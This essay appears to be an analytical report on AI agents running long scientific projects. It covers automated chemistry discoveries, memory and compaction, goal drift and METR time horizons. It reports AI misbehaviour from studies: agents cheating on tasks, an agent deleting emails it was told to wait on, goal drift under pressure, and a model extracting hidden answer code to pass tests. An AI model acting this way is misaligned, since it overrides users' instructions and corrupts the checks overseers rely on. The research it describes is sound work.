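According to Jastrzębski, GPT-5.4 first treated TEMPO as an uncertain "mechanistic probe" that was unlikely to help the reaction. The laboratory tested ten oxidants across many combinations of starting molecules, and TEMPO stood out. He calls this "engineered serendipity" and thinks that with fewer experiments, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery.

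Whether to test an unlikely option depends mostly on how many experiments the lab can run. Suppose a chemist thinks an additive has a one-in-twenty chance of working. If she can test only three additives, she will leave it out. If each round has room for 5,000 reactions, testing it uses almost none of that capacity. An agent in the A-Lab, which ran only a few hundred experiments, could try far fewer long shots.

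Other accounts credit the model with more foresight. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.4 suggested that mild oxidants could improve the reaction, and Byrski told Buntz that the model hypothesized they would help with both yield and side products. The accounts may describe different stages, with doubts in the early reasoning and a firmer claim in the final proposal. The 9,574-word published record of the model's reasoning can't settle this, because OpenAI describes it as rewritten and Jastrzębski describes it as abridged.

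Jastrzębski's account, which credits large-scale experimentation, is more convincing than one in which the model predicted the result, although his company sells such experimentation and he has a reason to credit it. A model that knew TEMPO was the answer would not have needed a comparison of ten oxidants. GPT-5.4 deserves credit for putting TEMPO on the list, since chemists had not considered it as a systematic way to raise yields in this reaction, but the choice from that list depended on the experimental data.

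The explanation for TEMPO's effect also came afterwards. The team reports in its preprint that TEMPO suppresses a side reaction that destroys the boronic acid before it can couple. OpenAI still lists the mechanism as needing more work, and Jastrzębski says the model's reasoning about mechanisms is sometimes unclear or simplistic.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the ingredients that did not mix

The second project began on 2 October 2026. The fullest step-by-step account is a TechCrunch report, which appears in Ukrainian in Сизов (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*. The companies asked Gemini and Maria to propose several new ideas. People suggested looking at promising new reagents that might make a new reaction possible. They also asked for a "one-pot" procedure, in which every step happens in the same vessel, because this keeps costs down.

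Within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan for testing it. The starting materials were amines, which contain nitrogen, and aldehydes, which contain a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Both are common and varied. A standard reaction called reductive amination joins the two through the nitrogen atom. The system proposed then removing that nitrogen so that the carbon atoms on either side would bond to each other. Chemists use the term "skeletal editing" for this kind of precise change to a molecule's framework. Many drugs contain the resulting type of structure.

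Reports disagree about whether the system chose this goal. Сизов credits it with the idea of deleting the nitrogen, and Inc. Russia, which gives details that the TechCrunch report lacks, also says the researchers let the system pick a direction. РБК-Україна, citing Molecule.one, reports that the researchers asked it to find a way to remove one nitrogen atom and link two common parts of molecules, which would be a much narrower assignment. The more detailed accounts say the system chose the goal, and the shorter one may have merged the researchers' assignment with the system's idea. The difference matters a great deal to any claim about autonomy, because people chose the problem in nearly every earlier project.

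On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots ran it two days later. Six days after that, Maria's analysis showed some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen was still there.

Chemists tested the products themselves and found the cause. Two starting ingredients, used together in nearly all of the 384 experiments, were incompatible. The team wrote that neither the people nor Gemini and Maria had noticed this beforehand, although the chemists had reviewed, changed and approved the plan.

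The failure also shows a limit of mass testing. In the TEMPO project, the oxidant varied from one reaction to the next, so a bad choice of oxidant spoiled only some of the reactions. Here almost every experiment contained the same bad pair, so one wrong assumption ruined nearly the whole batch. A plan with 384 experiments gives far fewer than 384 chances of success if they all depend on the same assumption, and an agent can vary only the assumptions it has thought to question.

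One experiment did work, and it lacked the problem ingredient. The chemists ran several more experiments themselves, then told Gemini and Maria to plan another automated round that replaced the ingredient and adjusted other conditions. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of the 96 attempts in that round succeeded. In one of the last runs, the laboratory tried seven reactions in a single vessel, and six gave the intended product. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

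The human chemists made the most important revision of the project. They worked out why the first round had failed, then decided to keep the idea and change an ingredient. The system then handled the redesign within those instructions. Molecule.one advertises that Maria's analysis of syntheses "requires no human analytical chemists". That may be true for routine measurements, but diagnosing this failure required human chemists.

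The team also reported that the AI attributed things to some of the papers it cited that they did not contain. The researchers think that more computing power would fix some of the weaknesses and that other weaknesses require better methods for running agents. They are not ready to hand the whole process over to the AI.

The procedure uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. According to Inc. Russia, the project produced 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* names the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. The missing matches are some evidence that the reaction can make molecules that drug researchers can't easily buy. They are weaker evidence that the molecules are new to science, and no evidence that they are useful. The dispute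 over the A-Lab's compounds involved a similar gap between evidence and conclusion.

The two projects are too different for their lengths, three months and then one, to show that the process is getting faster. The rounds with published sizes in the second project add up to fewer than 500 automated experiments, compared with 10,080 in the first. The end dates also mark different events. The first project's is 4 June, when the team shared its results with outside experts, and the second's is 1 November, when the final results came in. Molecule.one had also gained experience between the projects.

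According to Сизов, Jastrzębski thinks thousands of cycles without human involvement could lead to "alien science", with methods of discovery unlike those people use. Nobody has tried this. The first project had two cycles and the second had a handful, with people intervening between cycles.

### Longer projects with less to decide

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, a protein-engineering system that ran for about six months, twice as long as the TEMPO project. Its makers gave four agents the same goal of finding versions of a sugar-cutting enzyme that could survive higher temperatures. Each agent used Bayesian optimisation to choose the next protein sequences, which robots then made and tested. The agents searched in different ways, but all four found enzymes at least 12 °C more stable than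 the ones they started with.

People had chosen the enzyme family, the set of possible sequences and the property to improve, which was heat tolerance. They had also automated the test. SAMPLE's agents did not have to decide whether heat tolerance was worth pursuing, or read papers to find out what other chemists had tried. That is why they could choose their own experiments from round to round. They made the same kind of decision in the last month as in the first, and could judge their results by a number.

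The A-Lab falls somewhere in between, since it could replace a failed recipe but not a target. Сизов notes that scientists had to supply the initial idea both for the A-Lab and for a 2023 Carnegie Mellon University system that worked out how to make target compounds.

Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI system decided. SAMPLE ran about six times as long as the Gemini project but involved a much simpler series of choices. In the Gemini project, the team chose a problem, planned experiments, diagnosed a failure and tested how widely the reaction applied, all within 31 days. People took over when the type of decision changed unexpectedly.

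### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything known about the two Maria projects comes from the companies that ran them. OpenAI and Molecule.one measured the yields in the TEMPO project themselves. Molecule.one also ran the experiments in which, OpenAI says, people "independently validated" the final result. In those experiments, chemists repeated the reactions by hand, without the robots.

Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint and judged the result new enough to publish. Molecule.one had also searched the literature with standard tools, including CAS SciFinder. This is better support for novelty than the A-Lab had when its paper first appeared, but the reviewers did not have to run the reaction. In June, OpenAI described reproduction by independent laboratories as a stronger test that had yet to be done. No published account of either project reports such a reproduction.

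Byrski told Buntz that the protocols, the tables of conditions and the bench experiments are public, but that there was no plan to release the raw data from the automated reactions. An outside laboratory could therefore check whether TEMPO helps with a particular pair of molecules, but it couldn't reanalyse the 10,080 reactions behind the averages.

Who did what is harder to check than the chemistry. Another laboratory could confirm that the nitrogen deletion works by repeating it and getting the same product. To establish whether Gemini thought of the reaction, how much the chemists' guidance narrowed the search, and how many poor proposals they discarded, outsiders would need complete logs of the prompts, the rankings and the changes people made. For the TEMPO project, the public has only an edited version of the model's reasoning. The table relies on the developers' accounts and the press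 reports based on them.

| Project | Duration | Breadth of the goal | The system's decisions | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Maria | 4 March to 4 June 2026 | Broad: improve an important class of reaction | Focused on sulfonamides; generated and ranked proposals; suggested TEMPO; designed experiments; proposed the second cycle | Named the reaction class; steered between phases; chose four proposals; corrected and approved experiments; repeated reactions by hand; wrote the paper |
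| Gemini 4 Argon and Maria | 2 October to 1 November 2026 | Broad: find a new one-pot reaction (one report describes a narrower task) | Proposed nitrogen deletion, according to most accounts; planned 384 experiments; analysed results; redesigned the next round | Suggested where to look; required one pot; adjusted the plan; diagnosed the failure; ordered the change of ingredient |
| SAMPLE | About six months | Narrow: make one type of enzyme more heat-tolerant | Chose which sequences to test in each round | Chose the enzyme, the possible sequences, the property and the test |
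| A-Lab | 17 days | Narrow: make 57 listed compounds | Chose ingredients and temperatures; replaced failed recipes | Chose the targets and the definition of success; maintained the equipment; reworked some samples by hand |

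## How does an agent keep track of its work and its goal?

In the two chemistry projects with Maria, chemists read the shortlists, wrote new prompts between phases and remembered what the work was for. Without them, an agent would have to keep track of the work and its purpose using only what the scaffold puts into the model's next input. Over months, the record of the work becomes far too long to fit in that input. Developers have several ways to shorten or store the record, but so far these preserve results better than they preserve instructions. An agent can also drift from its goal while the goal is still in the input.

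### Why the record outgrows the context window

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with context windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. Some of their tasks have time limits of six or ten hours and produce several hundred thousand tokens in a single run. At 500,000 tokens a day, an agent would use 45 million in 90 days, more than 40 times the largest of those windows.

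Bigger context windows would help less than their size suggests. Salle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Models also did worse as the input grew, even when it contained everything they needed.

### What summaries leave out

The usual remedy is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do this. It warns that a summary can compress even the most recent work so heavily that the agent has to rediscover what it has just learned.

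Lost instructions are harder to notice than lost results. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program using only a runnable copy and its documentation. The first message gave three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Agents were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist in their summaries, but the first summary still omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule did not come back. Some of the increase may also come from a change in the mix of models, since the later averages include only runs that lasted long enough to produce that many summaries.

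Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents also cheated, but they began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

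Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as the work went on. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They think a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, which rarely includes prohibitions.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can break an instruction after its context is summarised. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before the summary. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In one, the summary had changed the task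 to deleting promotional and spam emails.

The same thing could happen over weeks in a laboratory. Suppose that on day 1 of the electrolyte search, a chemist tells the agent not to make any sulfides until she has checked the ventilation, because some of them release toxic hydrogen sulfide in damp air. The first summary includes her instruction and the reason for it. By day 9 the agent is busy with oxides, and the new summary lists sulfides only as "on hold". On day 23, a summary of that summary lists them among the families of compounds "not yet tested". By day 40, none of the oxides or halides has worked well enough, so the agent looks for a family it has not tried. It finds sulfides on the list and orders the ingredients, because nothing in its context shows that the chemist told it to wait.

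An instruction from day 1 is especially likely to be lost when an agent summarises its history. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most of the summarising methods kept a constraint more often if it came near the end of the text. Repeating a constraint or marking it as important also helped, but not enough to ensure that it was kept. Across their main tests, the methods kept an average of only 17% of constraints.

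### Files, lists and handovers

Despite these losses, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in Salle and colleagues' tests when the scaffold summarised early and often as when it summarised late and rarely. The models' code and results were in files they could reread. GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust, and its score on reproducing machine-learning papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when the scaffold summarised earliest.

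Files would help the electrolyte agent in the same way. If it records every sample, furnace temperature and conductivity reading, it can look them up later instead of having to remember them. But the chemist's instruction produces no sample or reading, so it will be in the files only if someone writes it there.

Salle and colleagues tried saving the agent's full history to a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find it. This did not clearly improve any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An archive is useful only if the agent searches it, and an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing from its summary has little reason to look.

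Keeping a separate list of instructions works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each message from the user, pick out any constraints, and add them to a list that the scaffold attached to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. When they gave a model two answers, one of which broke a constraint, it chose the other answer 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it.

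The electrolyte agent with such a list would probably still have the sulfide rule on day 40. But the list covers only what the user says, so it would miss a warning in a supplier's safety sheet. Someone also has to remove rules that no longer apply, or the agent will keep avoiding sulfides after the chemist has approved the ventilation. An agent can also break a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after the summary in the email test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

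A developer can also end an agent's work before its context fills up and start a fresh agent with a written handover. The new agent has plenty of room in its context, but its only record of the earlier work is what its predecessor wrote down. The handover might record that batch 31 conducted badly but omit that the furnace was faulty that week, leading the new agent to reject a good compound. Like a summary, it can also lose the sulfide rule. Salle and colleagues leave it to future work to compare summaries with dividing a task among agents with separate contexts.

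### Kosmos and its shared store of findings

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, combines fresh agents with a shared store of findings, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) call a "structured world model" in *Kosmos*. A scientist gives the system an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks, using parallel copies of two agents, one for analysing data and one for searching the literature. It then adds summaries of their results to the world model, which it queries to choose the next cycle's tasks. A literature agent can therefore follow up something that a data agent found an hour earlier, although neither has read the other's full record.

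A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, Kosmos carries out 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches per run, writing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. At roughly 10,000 tokens per paper, the papers alone would fill a million-token context window 15 times. When Kosmos judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports in which each statement cites a paper or the code that produced it.

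Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos can do months of human work in a run. Seven academic groups estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months. A second estimate, of about four months, counts 15 minutes for each paper Kosmos read and two hours for each analysis it ran. This second estimate measures how much Kosmos did, and a person might have reached the same findings without reading 1,500 papers. Neither estimate shows how well the world model would work over six months of elapsed time.

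The groups also reported more valuable findings as runs went from 5 to 20 cycles. But in a study of brain proteins, the team had Kosmos write reports after 8 and 35 cycles and found that the earlier discoveries formed a more cohesive narrative. People wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, and Kosmos used these to produce the final report.

To measure accuracy, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by searching the literature or doing their own analysis. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall:

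| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

The sample is small. The percentages are consistent with 47 of 55 analysis statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the low score for interpretations fits with what Mitchener and colleagues also report, that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to treat statistical significance as scientific importance.

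Interpretations matter most in a long project because they determine what the agent does next. In one run, Kosmos investigated why cooling protects the brains of mice. Certain molecules had become more abundant, and Kosmos examined whether the cells were recycling old material or making the molecules from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the molecules and the ingredients for making them, so it ruled out the second explanation. But the data included only the amounts present, not how fast the cells were making anything, so Mitchener and colleagues say the conclusion can't be definitive. If a world model recorded that explanation simply as "ruled out", the agent would have no reason to test it again in later cycles.

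If a plan depends on three interpretations, each with an independent 58% chance of being right, all three will be right only about 19% of the time. For three data analyses that each have an 85.5% chance, the figure is about 63%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Kosmos, because errors are rarely independent, later results can expose some of them, and the scientists rated final reports rather than entries in the world model. A shared store can also spread a mistake, since up to ten tasks in a cycle may rest on the same wrong entry. Similarly, nearly all of the Gemini project's first 384 experiments contained the same incompatible pair of ingredients.

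A scientist can use Kosmos's citations to rerun the code behind a statement and confirm a correlation, but this doesn't establish what the correlation means. Storing each measurement separately from its interpretation would probably help, because a later agent could then accept the measurement and question the interpretation. People can't correct the interpretation during a run, because this version of Kosmos doesn't let them intervene between cycles.

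### Three kinds of memory in InternAgent-1.5

*InternAgent-1.5* (2026), from the InternScience Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, divides the agent's memory into three parts by purpose. The task-episodic memory records each experiment's method, its measurements and whether the result improved on earlier ones. The strategy-procedural memory holds lessons about how to do research, including plans that failed and why. The semantic-knowledge memory keeps general conclusions from many experiments and a map of the ideas the system has already explored.

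The system searches these memories by similarity. When it considers a new hypothesis, for example, it retrieves the past experiments most similar to that hypothesis and adds them to the model's input. This keeps the input short, but the search may miss an old result that would change the decision if that result doesn't closely resemble the hypothesis.

The map of ideas also gives each possible objective a novelty score:

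novelty = 1 − (similarity to the closest idea already explored)

If the closest earlier idea has a similarity of 0.9, the new one scores 0.1. The score discourages the system from repeating similar ideas. In the electrolyte search, however, it would favour sulfides, because the agent had never tried anything like them. A system with this kind of memory would still need to store the chemist's rule separately.

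The evidence for the three memories is uneven. Adding the strategy-procedural memory reduced the system's average number of tool calls per question from 22.7 to 18.5 on GAIA, a test that requires web searches and other tools, and raised its accuracy on the middle level of difficulty from 84.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that involved improving algorithms, the system often returned to unproductive approaches when the team removed the task-episodic memory. For the semantic-knowledge memory, the team offers case studies but no measured comparison. None of these tests shows whether the memories would stay useful over months as outdated conclusions accumulated.

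### Drifting from a goal that is still in view

Better memory would not prevent goal drift, an agent's departure over time from the goal it was instructed to pursue. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using an agent that managed a simulated investment fund. Its standing instructions, which stayed in its context, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months of trading. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

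Some runs put the agent under pressure. For example, an agent with the goal of cutting emissions might read that rival funds were doing better or receive emails from investors demanding higher returns. The messages never included a direct instruction to change its goal. In other runs, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions.

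Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline in which the agent had only its original goal. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For runs with a temporary goal, they also measured drift through inaction, or how much of the portfolio stayed in the wrong stocks because the agent had not sold them. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum.

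All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores for drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally considered the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell greatly in every model when the instructions included a sentence that called the assigned goal the "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one.

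That wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch back from a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift through action in 240 runs and only slight drift through inaction, even after 64 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. It kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. The other three models all drifted substantially, GPT-4o mini after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. A laboratory agent with the same problem would start the right new experiments but let an obsolete series keep using the furnace.

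The temporary goal in these runs is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) give a scientific example in *Inherited Goal Drift*. A thorough literature review helps a research project succeed, but an agent might mistake the review for the project. It could then spend months reading and classifying papers without ever choosing an experiment, even though each step was sensible by itself. The consequences could be worse with other instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or power.

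Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted simply because the original instruction was so far back in the text. When they replaced the record of the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and actions with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence that agents tend to continue the pattern of behaviour they see in their context. They also advise against using the simulation to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low drift scores show that the simulation is too simple to test them reliably. Another limitation is that real agents are unlikely to face such a stark choice between two goals.

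### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift.

The researchers then gave the models the record of a run in which a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, had drifted from its goal, and had them continue from there. The instructions still stated the correct goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

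Models found it even harder to take over after a temporary goal. When GPT-4o mini's temporary phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most other models recognised the correct goal and invested new money to match it, but did not sell the holdings they inherited.

A year-long scientific project will probably outlast the model that starts it. Suppose the first model on the electrolyte project spends three months improving the conductivity of a compound known to react with the electrode, because conductivity is easy to measure. A better model takes over and reads the original goal, followed by records of 200 experiments aimed only at improving conductivity. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the model may not correct this. The new model might describe the goal accurately but continue the same kind of experiments.

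Changing the goal partway through can cause a similar problem. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. A chemist who edits the agent's instructions in the fourth month should therefore check that its experiments change too.

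This makes it hard to decide how much a new agent should read. An agent that reads the complete record can see the reasons behind earlier choices but may pick up bad habits. A short handover avoids some of those habits but may omit the sulfide rule. The two drift studies used full records and did not test written handovers. A reasonable compromise would be to give the new agent the original instructions word for word, the results, and a list of current rules, then ask it to justify any experiments already under way before continuing them.

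Inherited drift also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues ran a second simulation in which agents sorted the queue in a hospital emergency room, and most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A materials project, with its many possible actions and unfinished experiments, seems more like managing a portfolio.

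But preventing drift is not always good. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long periods currently limits the harm they could do through deception or manipulation. An agent that holds firmly to its goal may also resist correction, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. In their hospital simulation, for example, the agent's instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages urging it to treat the sickest first, and the deaths of patients in the queue, put pressure on it to drift. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, yet an agent that kept uninsured critical patients waiting behind healthier insured ones received a drift score of zero.

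## How does the chance of success fall as projects get longer?

An agent that remembers its instructions and keeps to its goal will still make mistakes, and a longer project gives it more chances to make a serious one. Suppose the electrolyte search has ten stages, each depending on the one before, and the agent succeeds at each stage 80% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

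If the agent notices every failure and retries the failed stage once, each stage has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% chance of success, and the whole project has a 66% chance. If it notices only half of its failures, the chance drops to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 88% per stage and 28% for the project.

So noticing failures matters as much as avoiding them. The agent that notices half of its failures would have to get about 93% of stages right at the first attempt, instead of 80%, to match an agent that notices every failure. That means cutting its failure rate by nearly two thirds.

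Many laboratory failures are hard to notice. A broken furnace may trigger an error message, but a misidentified compound, like those in the dispute over the A-Lab, looks like any other result.

Retries also help less than this arithmetic suggests, because attempts at the same task are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

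Suppose each stage of the electrolyte search has a one-in-ten chance of being impossible for the agent, and the agent succeeds at the others 89% of the time. The average success rate per stage is still 80%. But even if the agent notices every failure and retries it once, the chance of finishing the project falls from 66% to about 31%. Repeating the first round of the Gemini project, for example, would not have helped while the plan still included the incompatible ingredients.

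### How METR measures time horizons

Nobody has measured how often agents complete three-month research projects. The closest systematic evidence comes from METR's tests on much shorter tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of the successful attempts. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

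METR then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, S(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, S(t) is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%.

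The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The first four rows below come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the next two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

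| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |

The later figures are much less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, but METR has few tasks hard enough for the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

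GPT-5.6 Sol's range is also so wide because the estimate depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated the model in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the resulting estimates reliable. Cheating is also a problem for the retry calculation, because nobody will know to repeat a failed stage if the agent can make it pass its check.

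On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the update's results second-hand, citing the news site The Information. According to Faisal, METR has added much longer tasks, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

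### Does an agent have a half-life?

To say anything about a three-month project, someone has to extend the curve far beyond the tasks METR has tested, and the result depends heavily on the curve's shape. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The chance of success is then

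S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is again the time a person would need and T is the agent's 50% horizon, or "half-life". With a half-life of 16 hours, an agent completes half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. The reasoning is that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them.

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its half-life, or 50% horizon (solving 0.8 = 2^(−t/T) for t, where T is the half-life). An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to METR's published results. In the newer set, the 80% horizon was no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon for 19 of the 20 models. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80%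 horizon of four hours at most. The half-life model fits METR's older set better, where the ratio for GPT-5 is about 0.29.

Agents therefore seem to fail more often at short tasks, and less often at long ones, than a constant risk would predict. In February 2026 Ord accepted this and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. He concluded that agents' hazard rates, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute if they have not failed yet, "systematically decline as the task goes on".

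If he is right, an agent that gets through the first week of a project has probably got through the riskiest part. But the evidence does not establish that he is, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. Most of the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, so only 24% of the survivors fail in the second hour, and 19% of the remainder fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls even though the hourly risk on each task stays the same. Zhao proves that, however good the data, curves like METR's cannot show whether the risk really declines or the tasks are mixed in this way.

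Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two, because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao used these runs and found no clear evidence for any model that the risk falls during a task. The evidence pointed the other way for five leading models in the older data and for nine of ten leading models in the newer data, but for none of those ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. These results also depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, such as that task difficulty varies in the same way at every length.

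An agent's risk of failure could plausibly rise during a task. Later steps build on earlier mistakes, and an agent that reads its own mistakes in its context may be more likely to make new ones, which researchers call self-conditioning. The trading experiments gave some support for a similar effect. But Zhao's results would look the same if a two-hour task were more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Experiments that score errors step by step, such as those in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha and colleagues, study more directly whether the risk rises. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the first part of a task, then on longer and longer parts of it, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

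People's chances also fall as tasks get longer, but apparently more slowly than agents' do. Zhao cites an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who modeled the chance of completing a task of length t as S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a smaller κ means a slower fall. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Suppose a person and an agent both complete half of all one-hour tasks. With κ at 0.37, the person would complete about 14% of 16-hour tasks, and an agent with κ at 0.75 would complete about 0.4%.

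### From 16 hours to 500

Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. The table compares the half-life model with the kind of curve METR uses, assuming a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1.

| Time a person needs | Half-life model | METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 29% |
| 500 hours | About 4 in 10 billion | 3% |

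Below 16 hours, where nearly all of METR's tasks fall, the two curves never differ by more than five percentage points. At 500 hours, one curve puts the chance of success about 80 million times as high as the other. METR's data are not enough to tell which is more accurate, and neither curve is a good forecast of a real project.

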